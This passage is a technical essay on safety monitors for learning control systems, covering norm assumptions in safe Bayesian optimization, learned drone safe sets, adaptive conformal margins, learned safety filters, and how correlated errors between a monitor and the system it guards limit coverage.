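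Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as a kind of energy that penalises rapid wiggles, and found none that lets engineers get a value for B from what they know about a machine. Intuition doesn't help much either, because the norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists norms for some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1. The wave sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 with the roughest of three related kernels and 64.7 with the smoothest. The V-shaped function |x| has a norm of 1.5 with the roughest kernel and an infinite norm with the other two, so no B is large enough for those two.

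In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice if it depends on a norm bound. New work often still makes this assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the norm is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on it. The second paper argues that no behaviour can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge of the machine. That is true, but it shows only that designers have to assume something, not that they should assume a norm bound, which they can hardly check.

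### Kernels fitted to the flights they judge

The usual way to choose a length-scale is to take the value that makes the readings so far most probable. This can go wrong when there are few readings, as Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) explain in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*. A short and a long length-scale may then fit the readings about equally well, and if the long one is chosen, the confidence interval widens too slowly away from the data.

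On Sarcos, a data set from a robot arm, 98% of held-out points fell outside the confidence bound of a process fitted to 850 readings. With 10,000 readings, 97% still fell outside it, so more data did not repair the fit.

Their remedy is to compute a range that contains the true length-scale with 95% probability and to calculate the uncertainty from the shortest value in that range. This cut the misses on Sarcos to 8% with 850 readings and 1% with 10,000. It helped much less on a set of house prices, where 35% of points still fell outside the bound, compared with 48% for the ordinary fit. The remedy also needs prior probabilities for the length-scales, and it assumes that f is a random draw from one of the corresponding Gaussian processes. If the true length-scale is shorter than the prior allows, the bound is again too narrow. The factor given by their theorem was so large that they replaced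 it in the experiments with the rule-of-thumb value of 2.

A safe search probably makes the fitting problem worse, because it takes readings only where the machine already behaves well. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues point out that f is likely to be roughest in the unsafe region. Their example is a machine whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999, a deviation shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Trials well on the stable side would show a smooth function, so the monitor would fit a long length-scale and then use it to judge settings close to the boundary.

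*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on antenna tuning, reports that raising the kernel's length-scale from 1 to 4 widens the safe region and raises the risk of choosing unsafe points. According to *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), earlier projects that refitted the kernel during a SafeOpt search violated their safety limits. Many designers therefore fix the kernel in advance, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. However, the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown function.

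### Computing β instead of guessing it

The first response to these problems is to keep SafeOpt but calculate β from the rigorous formula in every round. Fiedler and colleagues call this Real-β-SafeOpt. A designer who uses it still has to know the kernel, the size of the noise, the maximum slope L and the norm limit B. The table shows results on 100 functions whose true norm was 10, with 10,000 runs per function. Performance is 100% if the algorithm ends at the best setting and 0% if it ends at the safety threshold.

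| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

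With the correct B, the algorithm was never unsafe. With a B four times too small, it was unsafe in 13% of runs on the worst function, although the formula was set to allow 1%. An engineer can't rely on the average across functions, which was below that limit at 0.86%, because they have one machine and don't know whether its function is easy or hard.

A wrong length-scale also broke the guarantee. When they made it four times too long, 12.57% of runs were unsafe. (They also give a rate of 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot be lower than the average, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.)

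### A monitor that permits nothing

Setting B very high for safety prevents many runs from starting. In the table, two thirds of the runs never started when B was twice its true value, and 30% never started even when B was correct.

In the drone example, one reading of 2 at x = 0 leaves a standard deviation there of about 0.1. If B = 20, β is about 23 and the lower bound is 1.98 − 2.31 = −0.33, so the monitor can't confirm that the setting is safe even though the drone has just flown there with plenty of margin. Repeated flights at x = 0 narrow the interval there, but even after 100 of them, the lower bounds at other settings would let the monitor certify only those within about 0.08 of x = 0. A search over settings 0.1 apart would therefore never leave x = 0.

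Tokmak and colleagues show the same thing on a test function. When they set B to five times the true norm, their version of the algorithm could not certify any setting. As with the Bayesian guardrail that keeps blocking a landing, the caution prevents the trials that could have shown it was excessive. Even with more data, B would not fall, because it is an input to the calculation.

Nor does anyone know what counts as a generous B, because doubling a norm has no practical meaning comparable to doubling a braking distance.

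### A slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Designers supply the maximum slope L, which the original SafeOpt needs as well, and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a trial at x, the algorithm adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if

reading at x − E − L × distance ≥ threshold.

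The proof uses SafeOpt's slope argument, with the reading minus E as the lower bound at x. With a reading of 2, L = 2 and E = 0.1, the drone may try settings up to 0.95 away from x. The guarantee does not involve δ. If L, E and the starting settings are right, no trial is unsafe.

The Gaussian process still determines which certified setting to try next, so a bad β or a badly fitted kernel can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. Engineers can therefore adjust both during the search. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, for example, refits the kernel while tuning. The safety rule is also slightly more independent of the explorer because it no longer relies on the explorer's model, although both still rely on the same readings.

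LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the experiments and performed better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The absence of unsafe runs was guaranteed, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether engineers can find L for a real machine. If L is too low, LoSBO fails just as SafeOpt does. In the example where the margin falls from 2 to −1 over a distance of 0.3, the real slope reaches at least 10, and a monitor with L = 2 would approve the dangerous setting. An error larger than E can also lead the monitor to approve a dangerous setting, and the common bell-curve model of noise puts no limit on the size of an error.

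In *PACSBO* (2024), Tokmak, Schön and Baumann object that L and E are usually unknown too, and that L is hard to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating L from trials won't work, because those trials would already have to be safe. They suggest taking L from physics or from a detailed simulation.

A trustworthy L is easy to find for some quantities. With the drone's stopping distance of v²/10, each extra metre per second of descent reduces the margin by at most 0.6 metres at speeds up to 3 metres per second. If the air weakens the braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, that limit rises to about 0.86 metres. An engineer can check and dispute such a figure, which is hardly possible with a norm. For the numbers inside a controller, where a tiny change can make the machine unstable, a trustworthy L may be as hard to find as B.

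An L that is too high mostly slows the search. With L = 10, each reading of 2 still extends the safe set, but only by 0.19. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, though they haven't seen one.

### Learning the norm from data

The third reply is to estimate the norm from the readings, but finite data alone give only a lower limit. Wenzel and colleagues explain that the norm of the simplest function through the readings is easy to compute, but the true function may be far more complex. A narrow spike between two readings would raise the norm without changing either reading. Every upper estimate therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves between readings.

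PACSBO uses a neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, to predict the norm of f from the norm of the Gaussian process mean and the density of the readings. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that agree with the readings and checks that the prediction is at least as large as their average norm plus a margin for sampling error. For a function with a true norm of 1, the prediction must be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the algorithm is cautious at first and becomes less so as data come in.

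The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, and that the estimate may then be too low, especially when the true norm is very large, there are few readings and the random bumps are too small. In one test, they deliberately made the random bumps too small, and the network gave some protection. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt, with a B five times too low, did not. However, the formal guarantee meant little in that test.

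Their 2025 method instead assumes that the norm of f is one more draw from the same source as the norms of 1,000 random functions. It sets aside nearly 80 of the largest norms and uses the largest that remains as its estimate. The settings in the experiments allow up to a 10% chance that this estimate is too low. With another 1% allowed for the confidence interval, the guaranteed probability of a safe search is only about 89%, and that guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence.

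The method underestimated the norm twice in a test on 200 artificial functions. It had no unsafe trials when adjusting controllers in six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. It also had none in 30 trials on a real pendulum that has to balance upright. In the simulated tasks, SafeOpt was often unsafe with a low guess for the norm, and with a high guess it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

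These results are better than guessing, but the 200 test functions were sums of random bumps, much like the random functions the method uses for comparison. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the process that produced the real machine, so the random functions amount to a prior on f. If the real function is rougher than that prior suggests, the estimate can be too low, and the readings may not show this.

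The most accurate estimates of the norm come from Wenzel and colleagues, who measure how fast the norm of the simplest fitting function levels off as the readings become denser. On functions with known norms, their estimates were nearly exact. But the method requires noise-free readings on a dense grid, up to 513 points for a function of one variable and 6,561 for two, and it does not cover the kernel used in the drone example. It also requires that f already be safe to sample. The method therefore suits a control law that engineers can compute offline, but not a drone whose safe settings are still unknown, because flying a dense grid of settings could include unsafe ones.

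### Caution has to reach the assumptions

Raising β in the lower bound μ − βσ may not make a monitor more cautious if its kernel was learned optimistically. In the drone example, if someone raises β from 2 to 3 but also fits the length-scale to a few calm flights and gets a value twice as long, the certified distance grows from 0.82 to 1.20, because the longer length-scale implies that f changes more slowly. If a monitor should learn more conservatively than the system it guards, that has to apply to how it gets its kernel, B and L, as well as to the formula that uses them.

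In practice, though, there is pressure to lower B. A B that is too high stalls the search at once, while one that is too low can go unnoticed, as misses do. A team that adjusts B only when something looks wrong will therefore lower it more readily than raise it.

One countermeasure lets data change the assumptions only in the cautious direction. In 2019, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause proposed a search that gradually shortens the length-scale and raises the norm limit, so that the model eventually covers the true function. But as Tokmak and colleagues point out, nobody can tell when it does, and the method gives no safety guarantee. The first flights still depend entirely on what the designers knew beforehand.

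## Monitors that keep learning in operation

A monitor that keeps learning after deployment can correct some of its designers' wrong assumptions if its measurements reveal them before an accident does. Fisac and colleagues built such a monitor for their quadrotor. The monitor starts with a worst-case safe set, revises that set as flight data come in, and hands control to the fallback when new readings contradict its model.

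### A safe set with a second check

The monitor's model of vertical flight includes thrust and gravity. Everything else goes into one unknown acceleration, the disturbance, which depends on the drone's height and speed. The designers start with a limit on the disturbance, such as ±1.5 metres per second squared.

The monitor then treats flight as a game in which the air always produces the most harmful disturbance within the limit and the fallback applies the best thrust against it. Each state's value is the smallest clearance from the floor or ceiling that the drone would ever have in this game. The safe set contains the states whose value isn't negative, and the fallback takes over at the edge of this set.

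Once flight data are available, a Gaussian process replaces the uniform limit. Its 95% interval at each height and speed becomes the new limit there, and the computer solves the game again. Solving it took about two seconds, too slow for every control cycle, so between solutions the monitor runs a faster check. It computes the probability, given all readings so far, that the disturbance at the drone's current state lies within the limit used to compute the current safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback takes over, even when the drone is well inside the set.

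The probability starts at 95%. If the uncertainty stays the same, the probability falls to 83% when new readings move the estimated disturbance by one standard deviation, and to 48% when they move it by two.

An early retreat can keep the drone safe even if the model is wrong in places. The states with a value of at least 0.3 metres, for example, form a smaller set inside the safe set, and every other value defines its own set in the same way. Fisac and colleagues prove that the fallback can keep the drone inside any one of these nested sets if the limit on the disturbance is correct all along that set's boundary, even if it is wrong elsewhere. A drone that retreats early still has several boundaries between itself and the floor, and the limit needs to be correct along only one of them.

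Checking a whole boundary is hard because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The experiments therefore checked only the current state, which gives no guarantee for the rest of the flight but some warning if the air changes gradually. Suppose the disturbance is 0.5 metres per second squared below the limit, and this margin can shrink by at most 1 metre per second squared for each metre the drone moves. If the drone flies at 2 metres per second, the disturbance will stay within the limit for at least another quarter of a second.

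### Ten seconds of data, and a fan

In one experiment, the controller and the monitor both learned during a drone's flight. The drone had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres, starting with a limit of ±1.5 metres per second squared. After 10 seconds the monitor fitted its first Gaussian process, and at about 12 seconds it switched to a larger safe set.

The new safe set was too large because the model used to compute it was based on too few readings. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new limits, and the check handed control to the fallback several times, which kept the drone away from the floor. A second model, fitted to the first 20 seconds of flight, produced a safe set between the first two in size. After that, the check no longer needed to intervene.

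The other test introduced a change that the monitor was given no information about. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a limit of ±2 metres per second squared, which amply covered its normal model error. At about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground that blew at the drone from the side and slightly upward. The monitor did not recompute its safe set in this test, so only the check could respond.

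Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the drone retreated from the disturbed air and stayed out of it for the rest of the flight. When the planned path led down a second time, the check intervened again.

This is good evidence that the check can matter, but it comes from one flight with the check and one without. The fan's effect also grew as the drone descended, so the first contradictory readings came while the drone still had room to climb. If the air had changed abruptly from calm to disturbed, there might have been no such warning.

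### Loosening needs more evidence than tightening

The monitor learned in two ways during the second flight. It expanded its safe set because the data suggested calmer air than the designers had assumed, and it tightened its control when readings were worse than the model had predicted. Expanding the set by mistake can lose the drone, whereas tightening control unnecessarily only wastes some practice time. Expansion is also justified only if every state in the new set is safe, including many that the drone has never visited, while a few bad readings in one place are enough to justify tightening.

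The 95% intervals of Fisac and colleagues do not quite support such a broad claim. Each interval has a 95% chance of being right at its own state, but the chance that all of them are right is lower. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much wider the intervals must be to hold everywhere at once. In its example, where the unknown velocity has two components, a region of about 2.1 standard deviations gives 90% confidence at a single state. Having the same confidence at all 15,129 combinations of state and command on the grid at once takes 4.7 standard deviations, and the paper's bound for the continuous range between the grid points takes about 6.5.

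The wider regions still left a useful safe set, which contained 75% of the truly safe states with the grid version and 63% with the continuous one. But these were simulations in which the true dynamics came from the assumed Gaussian process, and the 100 readings were fixed and had no noise. The guarantee covers one such data set, so if a monitor recomputed its safe set 50 times with a 1% risk each time, the theorem would guarantee only that the total risk is at most 50%. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound avoids this problem because it holds after every reading, but it needs the norm limit B.

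### A margin that follows the errors

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts a safety margin according to how often recent predictions were too optimistic. It needs neither a kernel nor a norm limit.

Suppose a car's monitor predicts the smallest clearance from any obstacle over the next few moments. Once those moments have passed, it records how far the prediction exceeded the true clearance. It sets its margin so that a share 1 − δ(t) of the recorded excesses lie within it, and raises an alarm if the predicted clearance minus the margin is below zero. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps δ(t) constant and needs exchangeable data, as CORA does. The adaptive version changes it after every step:

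δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t))

Here δ is the target error rate and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The term e(t) is 1 after an error, meaning the last excess was larger than the margin, and 0 otherwise. A lower δ(t) means a wider margin.

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers δ(t) by 0.0045 and a quiet step raises it by 0.0005, so one error tightens the monitor as much as nine quiet steps loosen it. With a target of 1%, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

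Tightening is still slow in absolute terms. One error moves the margin only from the 90th percentile of the recorded excesses to the 90.45th. It takes 23 errors in a row to lower δ(t) from 0.1 to below zero. The margin then becomes infinite, and the monitor raises an alarm whatever it predicts. A larger γ speeds up tightening but makes the margin less stable.

The method's attraction is a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, however the world changes. After T steps, the error rate differs from the target by at most

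(max(δ(1), 1 − δ(1)) + γ) / (Tγ),

where δ(1) is the starting value. For T = 1,000 and δ(1) = 0.1, this is 0.905/5 = 0.181, so the error rate is only sure to lie between 0 and 28.1%.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives separate limits for how far the error rate can be above or below the target. The upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety, is much tighter. The error rate can exceed the 10% target by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/5 = 0.021, for a maximum of 12.1%. The looser limit of 0.181 applies to error rates below the target, where the monitor is more cautious than its designers asked.

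The bigger weakness is that the guarantee limits only the average error rate, so errors can still cluster. Suppose 880 steps pass without an error. By then δ(t) has risen to 0.54, and the margin covers fewer than half of the recorded excesses. If conditions then worsen so fast that each excess is larger than any before, the monitor can make 120 errors in a row before the margin becomes infinite. That is 12% of 1,000 steps, so the guarantee still holds.

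The rule also keeps loosening as long as nothing goes wrong. After 1,800 steps without a problem, δ(t) reaches 1 and the margin has shrunk to the smallest excess on record. Designers who set a target of 10% will get about 10% in the long run, even where the monitor could have done better.

An error in this sense need not be dangerous. If the monitor predicts a clearance of 2 metres with a margin of 0.5 and the true clearance is 1.2, that counts as an error, but the car is still safe. Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on danger itself, but only for runs in which the monitor never raises an alarm. Over 1,000 steps without an alarm, the average probability that the safety condition holds is at least 87.9%, which is far too low for a road vehicle.

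### Two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated cars with neural network controllers. One was a small racing car that used 21 lidar beams to steer through a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide. The researchers removed some of the beams or added noise to them. The other car drove on a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, after training with one.

The monitor predicted each car's path five steps ahead. It collected the cases where its predictions were furthest off, sorted them into groups and trained an additional predictor for each group. During a drive, it used whichever predictor best fitted the current situation. It kept the old predictor available because retraining improved predictions at corners but made them worse on the straights.

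The table gives averages over ten trials in the harshest conditions. Recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor raised an alarm for before they happened, and precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a violation. Warning time is measured in steps, with a maximum of five.

| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar beams missing | No margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
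| | Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| | Adaptive margin and new predictors | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Strong lidar noise | No margin | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.02 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 |
| | Adaptive margin and new predictors | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 |
| Up to five other vehicles | No margin | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| | Adaptive margin and new predictors | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

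With noise or extra traffic, the adaptive margin caught most of the violations that the plain prediction missed, but it also raised many more false alarms. The new predictors then removed some of those false alarms without lowering recall. A fixed conformal margin did less well. It was meant to cover 90% of the prediction errors, but it covered 72% under strong noise and 64% in the heaviest traffic.

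The results differed when beams were missing. The adaptive margin raised recall only to 0.56, the same as a fixed margin, and nearly all the improvement came from the new predictors, which also lowered precision from 0.92 to 0.76. Lin and colleagues explain that fewer predictions in this condition were bad enough to enter the collection, so the monitor had less data to retrain on. Retraining reduced the average position error by about a fifth, compared with about two fifths under strong noise, and the margin had to make up for the remaining error.

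So a wider margin is a poor substitute for a better model, at least when the model is wrong in a consistent way. But the margin can adjust while the car is driving, whereas these predictors needed thousands of passes through the collected cases.

The test was easier for the monitor than a real road would be. The monitor knew the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so lidar faults affected only the driver. The controllers had also finished learning. Lin and colleagues note that a controller that kept learning would keep changing the situations the monitor meets, and they leave that case for future work.

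### Filters that adapt and intervene

Two papers from 2026 apply the same rule to monitors that can take control. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold for switching to the fallback according to the errors. A neural network uses camera images to score the safety of a proposed action. One step later, the monitor computes an updated score from the next image. If the first score was higher, the difference is the error, and large recent errors raise the minimum score required for the next action.

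With the target set to 0.2 and γ to 0.05, one error outweighs four error-free steps, and five errors in a row from the start force a switch to the fallback. The fallback is itself a learned controller that nobody has verified.

In a simulated obstacle course, 1,000-step runs averaged 140 unsafe steps with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive one. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run in both cases. Without any filter, it reached almost six goals but took 287 unsafe steps. However, "unsafe" here means that the network's own score was too low. The theorem has the same limitation, since it bounds how often the learned score turns out worse than predicted, not how often the car collides.

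The bound also counts errors as a share of all steps, including the average of 424 in 1,000 when the fallback was in control. If all 200 permitted errors fell in the other 576 steps, the error rate while the ordinary controller was driving would be 35%.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how a monitor that judges itself can go wrong. Cao and Bansal trained several filters inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot will observe next. They then added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Huriot and colleagues' filter registered no error for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. This filter checks for error by comparing its score with an update, but the score was learned from the same wrong world model that the update relied on, so the two agreed. Another filter checked for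 disagreement among several predictors, but they also agreed, and the car crashed again.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares the predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. When recent differences are large, the filter widens a region around the next prediction, and it evaluates the action by the least safe state in that region. The region starts at the widest size the designers allow and narrows only when the predictions are accurate. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

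They also tested it on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the filters received camera images ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task with a similar mismatch, their filter completed the task most often, but the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures because it frequently stopped the arm altogether.

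The formal guarantee is modest here as well. For the settings of the simulated task, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that, over 100 steps, the prediction error exceeds the region's radius on at most 47% of them. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break this assumption by steering the robot into recovery movements absent from the calibration runs.

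### What the refused actions would have done

Lin and colleagues could calculate precision only because their simulated cars drove on after every alarm. When a monitor intervenes, the fallback replaces the refused action, so nobody finds out whether that action would have done harm. Misses can still be discovered, because the actions the monitor passes are carried out and their results can be observed.

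Suppose a monitor refuses 100 of 1,000 proposed actions, and two of the 900 it passes cause an accident. Any number of the 100 refused actions, from none to all, may have been dangerous, so the monitor's coverage could be anything from 0 to 98%. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

The guarded system also determines which actions the monitor sees. If a drone's controller proposes only gentle landings for a month, the monitor learns only about gentle landings. With adaptive conformal prediction, the monitor's margin shrinks during that month and is narrowest when the controller first tries something new. The margin can then be too narrow for the new action, even though every update was correct.

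Retraining on executed actions can have the same effect. In the example, accidents followed 0.2% of executed actions, but if all the refused actions were dangerous, 10.2% of all proposed actions were dangerous. A monitor retrained only on executed actions would underestimate the danger and become less strict, because its training data would leave out the dangerous actions it had blocked.

A monitor can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing a safe action permanently. The Bayesian guardrail that kept blocking a landing was one case, but this can happen without a pessimistic rule. Suppose a monitor permits each kind of landing until more than 5% of the attempts have ended in an accident, and then refuses it. A kind with a true risk of 1% should stay permitted. But a single accident in the first 19 attempts puts the observed rate above 5%, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%.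 The monitor then allows no further attempts, so it never corrects this false alarm unless it gets data from elsewhere. If early luck makes a dangerous kind of landing look safe instead, the monitor keeps permitting it until later accidents correct the estimate.

How much information a monitor loses by refusing an action depends on what it is learning. Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance depends on the drone's position and speed, not on the command. Under this assumption, the monitor can learn about the air equally well whether the fallback or the controller is flying, and it loses information only about states the drone never reaches. In the fan experiment, each descent gave the monitor new readings from the edge of the disturbed air, so it might have detected the change if the fan had stopped. A monitor that learns separately whether each action is safe can't learn about a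 refused action from flights under the fallback.

The controller loses information too. In the flight that began with free fall, the fallback took over so often at first that the readings showed little about what the controller's own commands would have done. This slowed the controller's learning, and it began to climb towards its target only after about 40 seconds.

The conformal filters have a subtler version of the problem, because they keep counting errors while the fallback is in control. If the fallback's movements are easy to predict, the filters count few errors and narrow the margin. The ordinary controller then regains control based on predictions about the fallback. None of the experiments isolates this effect, but the update rule allows it.

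### Separate tests and delayed updates

The missing outcomes have to come from outside normal operation. In the example with 100 refusals, engineers could choose 20 of the refused actions at random and replay them in a simulator. If two cause accidents, an estimated 10% of the refused actions were dangerous, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. The estimate is imprecise, but if the simulator is accurate, it is strong evidence that most of the refusals were unnecessary.

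Cao and Bansal used recorded throws in a similar way. For each of three conditions, they replayed 20 failed throws and 20 successful ones with each filter switched on. The failed throws showed which accidents a filter would prevent, and the successful ones which harmless actions it would spoil.

*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to select one of several driving networks according to the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to other traffic, or to switch to a slow fallback if it predicts that none of them is safe enough. Each training round runs one network in one simulated situation, so it shows whether that network broke the safety rule, for example by leaving its lane for more than 30 steps, but not whether the others would have. The algorithm therefore tests the combination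 of network and situation whose result is most uncertain, and retrains the monitor after every 25 rounds.

In a test with four networks, the share of safe drives levelled off at about 0.8 after roughly 200 rounds. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also prove that, if the risk follows their assumed statistical formula, the gap between their monitor and the best one of its type shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The method works because simulated crashes harm no one. On a real road, the same rule would send the car where its safety was most uncertain.

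Test cases also go out of date while the controller is learning, as Terrosi and colleagues showed in their driving study, so engineers have to keep adding new ones.

Delaying updates prevents a run of quiet steps alone from making the working monitor less strict. The monitor stays fixed for a period while a copy learns from the incoming data, and the copy replaces it only after passing a test on cases it hasn't trained on. However, the fixed monitor may keep missing a new danger until the next update.

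Designers can avoid this by delaying only the updates that loosen the monitor's limits. The quadrotor's monitor ran a check on every cycle and replaced its safe set about every ten seconds, without testing the new set first. Testing it against readings held back from those ten seconds might have exposed the mistake, but only if the drone had collected them where the model was wrong.

A monitor that tightens immediately but loosens only after a test will become stricter with every surprise, even a harmless one. Without new tests, it will eventually freeze as well.

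## What independence means, and how to measure it

A monitor prevents an accident only when the guarded system errs and the monitor does not, so designers want the two to be independent. Engineers use this word for three different things:

- *Separate construction*: the systems come from different teams, or use different code, sensors or training data.
- *Absence of influence*: neither system affects the other while people design or train them.
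- *Statistical independence*: an error by one system does not change the probability that the other errs on the same case.

Only statistical independence determines how many errors get past the monitor. Designers can't build it in directly, so they arrange the other two kinds and hope that it follows. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, notes that engineers had used the word loosely, speaking of developing programs "independently" to get "independent" programs that would fail "independently".

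The lidar monitor of Terrosi and colleagues was independent of the driver in the first two senses, but its coverage dropped between two stages of the driver's training. Coverage would have stayed the same if the monitor's misses had also been statistically independent of the driver's errors at both stages.

Training on separate data may also do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained pairs of small classifiers on the internal activations of two language models to judge whether a claim is true. They first trained both classifiers in a pair on the same examples, then on separate halves of the data. Splitting the data lowered the error correlation by only 0.043 for one type of classifier and did not lower it for the other. The pairs accepted the same false claims about as often as when they were trained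 on the same examples.

Influence between the two systems isn't always harmful. Vardal and colleagues deliberately let the sign reader influence their road-sign monitor by training the monitor on a record of the reader's failures. Isolation also has drawbacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Boeing decided against separately written versions of the 777's flight software. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

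### The joint failure rate

For each case that both the guarded system and the monitor face, let E₁ be 1 if the guarded system proposes a dangerous action and 0 otherwise. Let E₂ be 1 if the monitor would miss a dangerous action and 0 otherwise. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both systems err, so its average is the joint failure rate.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The joint failure rate is therefore p₁p₂ plus the covariance. The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). So

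joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate under statistical independence, and the second corrects for correlated errors. The table shows the result for a guarded system that errs in 10% of cases and a monitor that errs in 5%.

| Error correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 88% |
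| 0.25 | 2.1% | 79% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 50% |

The monitor errs in only 5% of cases, so the joint failure rate can't exceed 5%. Because the two error rates differ, the correlation can't reach 1. Its maximum here is 0.69, which it reaches when the monitor errs only where the guarded system does. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a share of its maximum. A correlation of 0.25 would be 36% of the maximum.

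Correlation can raise the joint failure rate here much more than it can lower it. Compared with independence, the best possible correlation lowers the rate by 0.5 percentage points, while the worst raises it by 4.5 points.

The imbalance grows as errors become rarer. If each system errs once in 1,000 cases, independence predicts one joint failure in a million cases. A correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most tests, raises that to 11 in a million. So two very reliable systems can look almost uncorrelated and still fail together far more often than independent systems would.

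### Counting joint failures

The direct way to measure ρ is to run both systems on the same cases and count their errors. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the guarded system errs 100 times, the monitor 50 times and both together 21 times. The joint failure rate is 2.1%, and solving the formula for ρ gives about 0.24. With only 21 joint failures, the 95% confidence interval for their expected number runs from about 13 to 32, which corresponds to a ρ between about 0.12 and 0.41.

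The monitor's error rate has to include cases in which the guarded system behaves well. In those cases, testers would have to show the monitor a dangerous action and record whether it refuses. If they test it only on the guarded system's own errors, they learn what share of those errors it catches, which is what they need for safety. But if that share is low, they can't tell whether the monitor's errors are correlated with the system's or the monitor is poor everywhere.

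Counting failures becomes impractical when they are very rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Two such systems would fail together once in a million demands if they were independent, and confirming that rate directly would take about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

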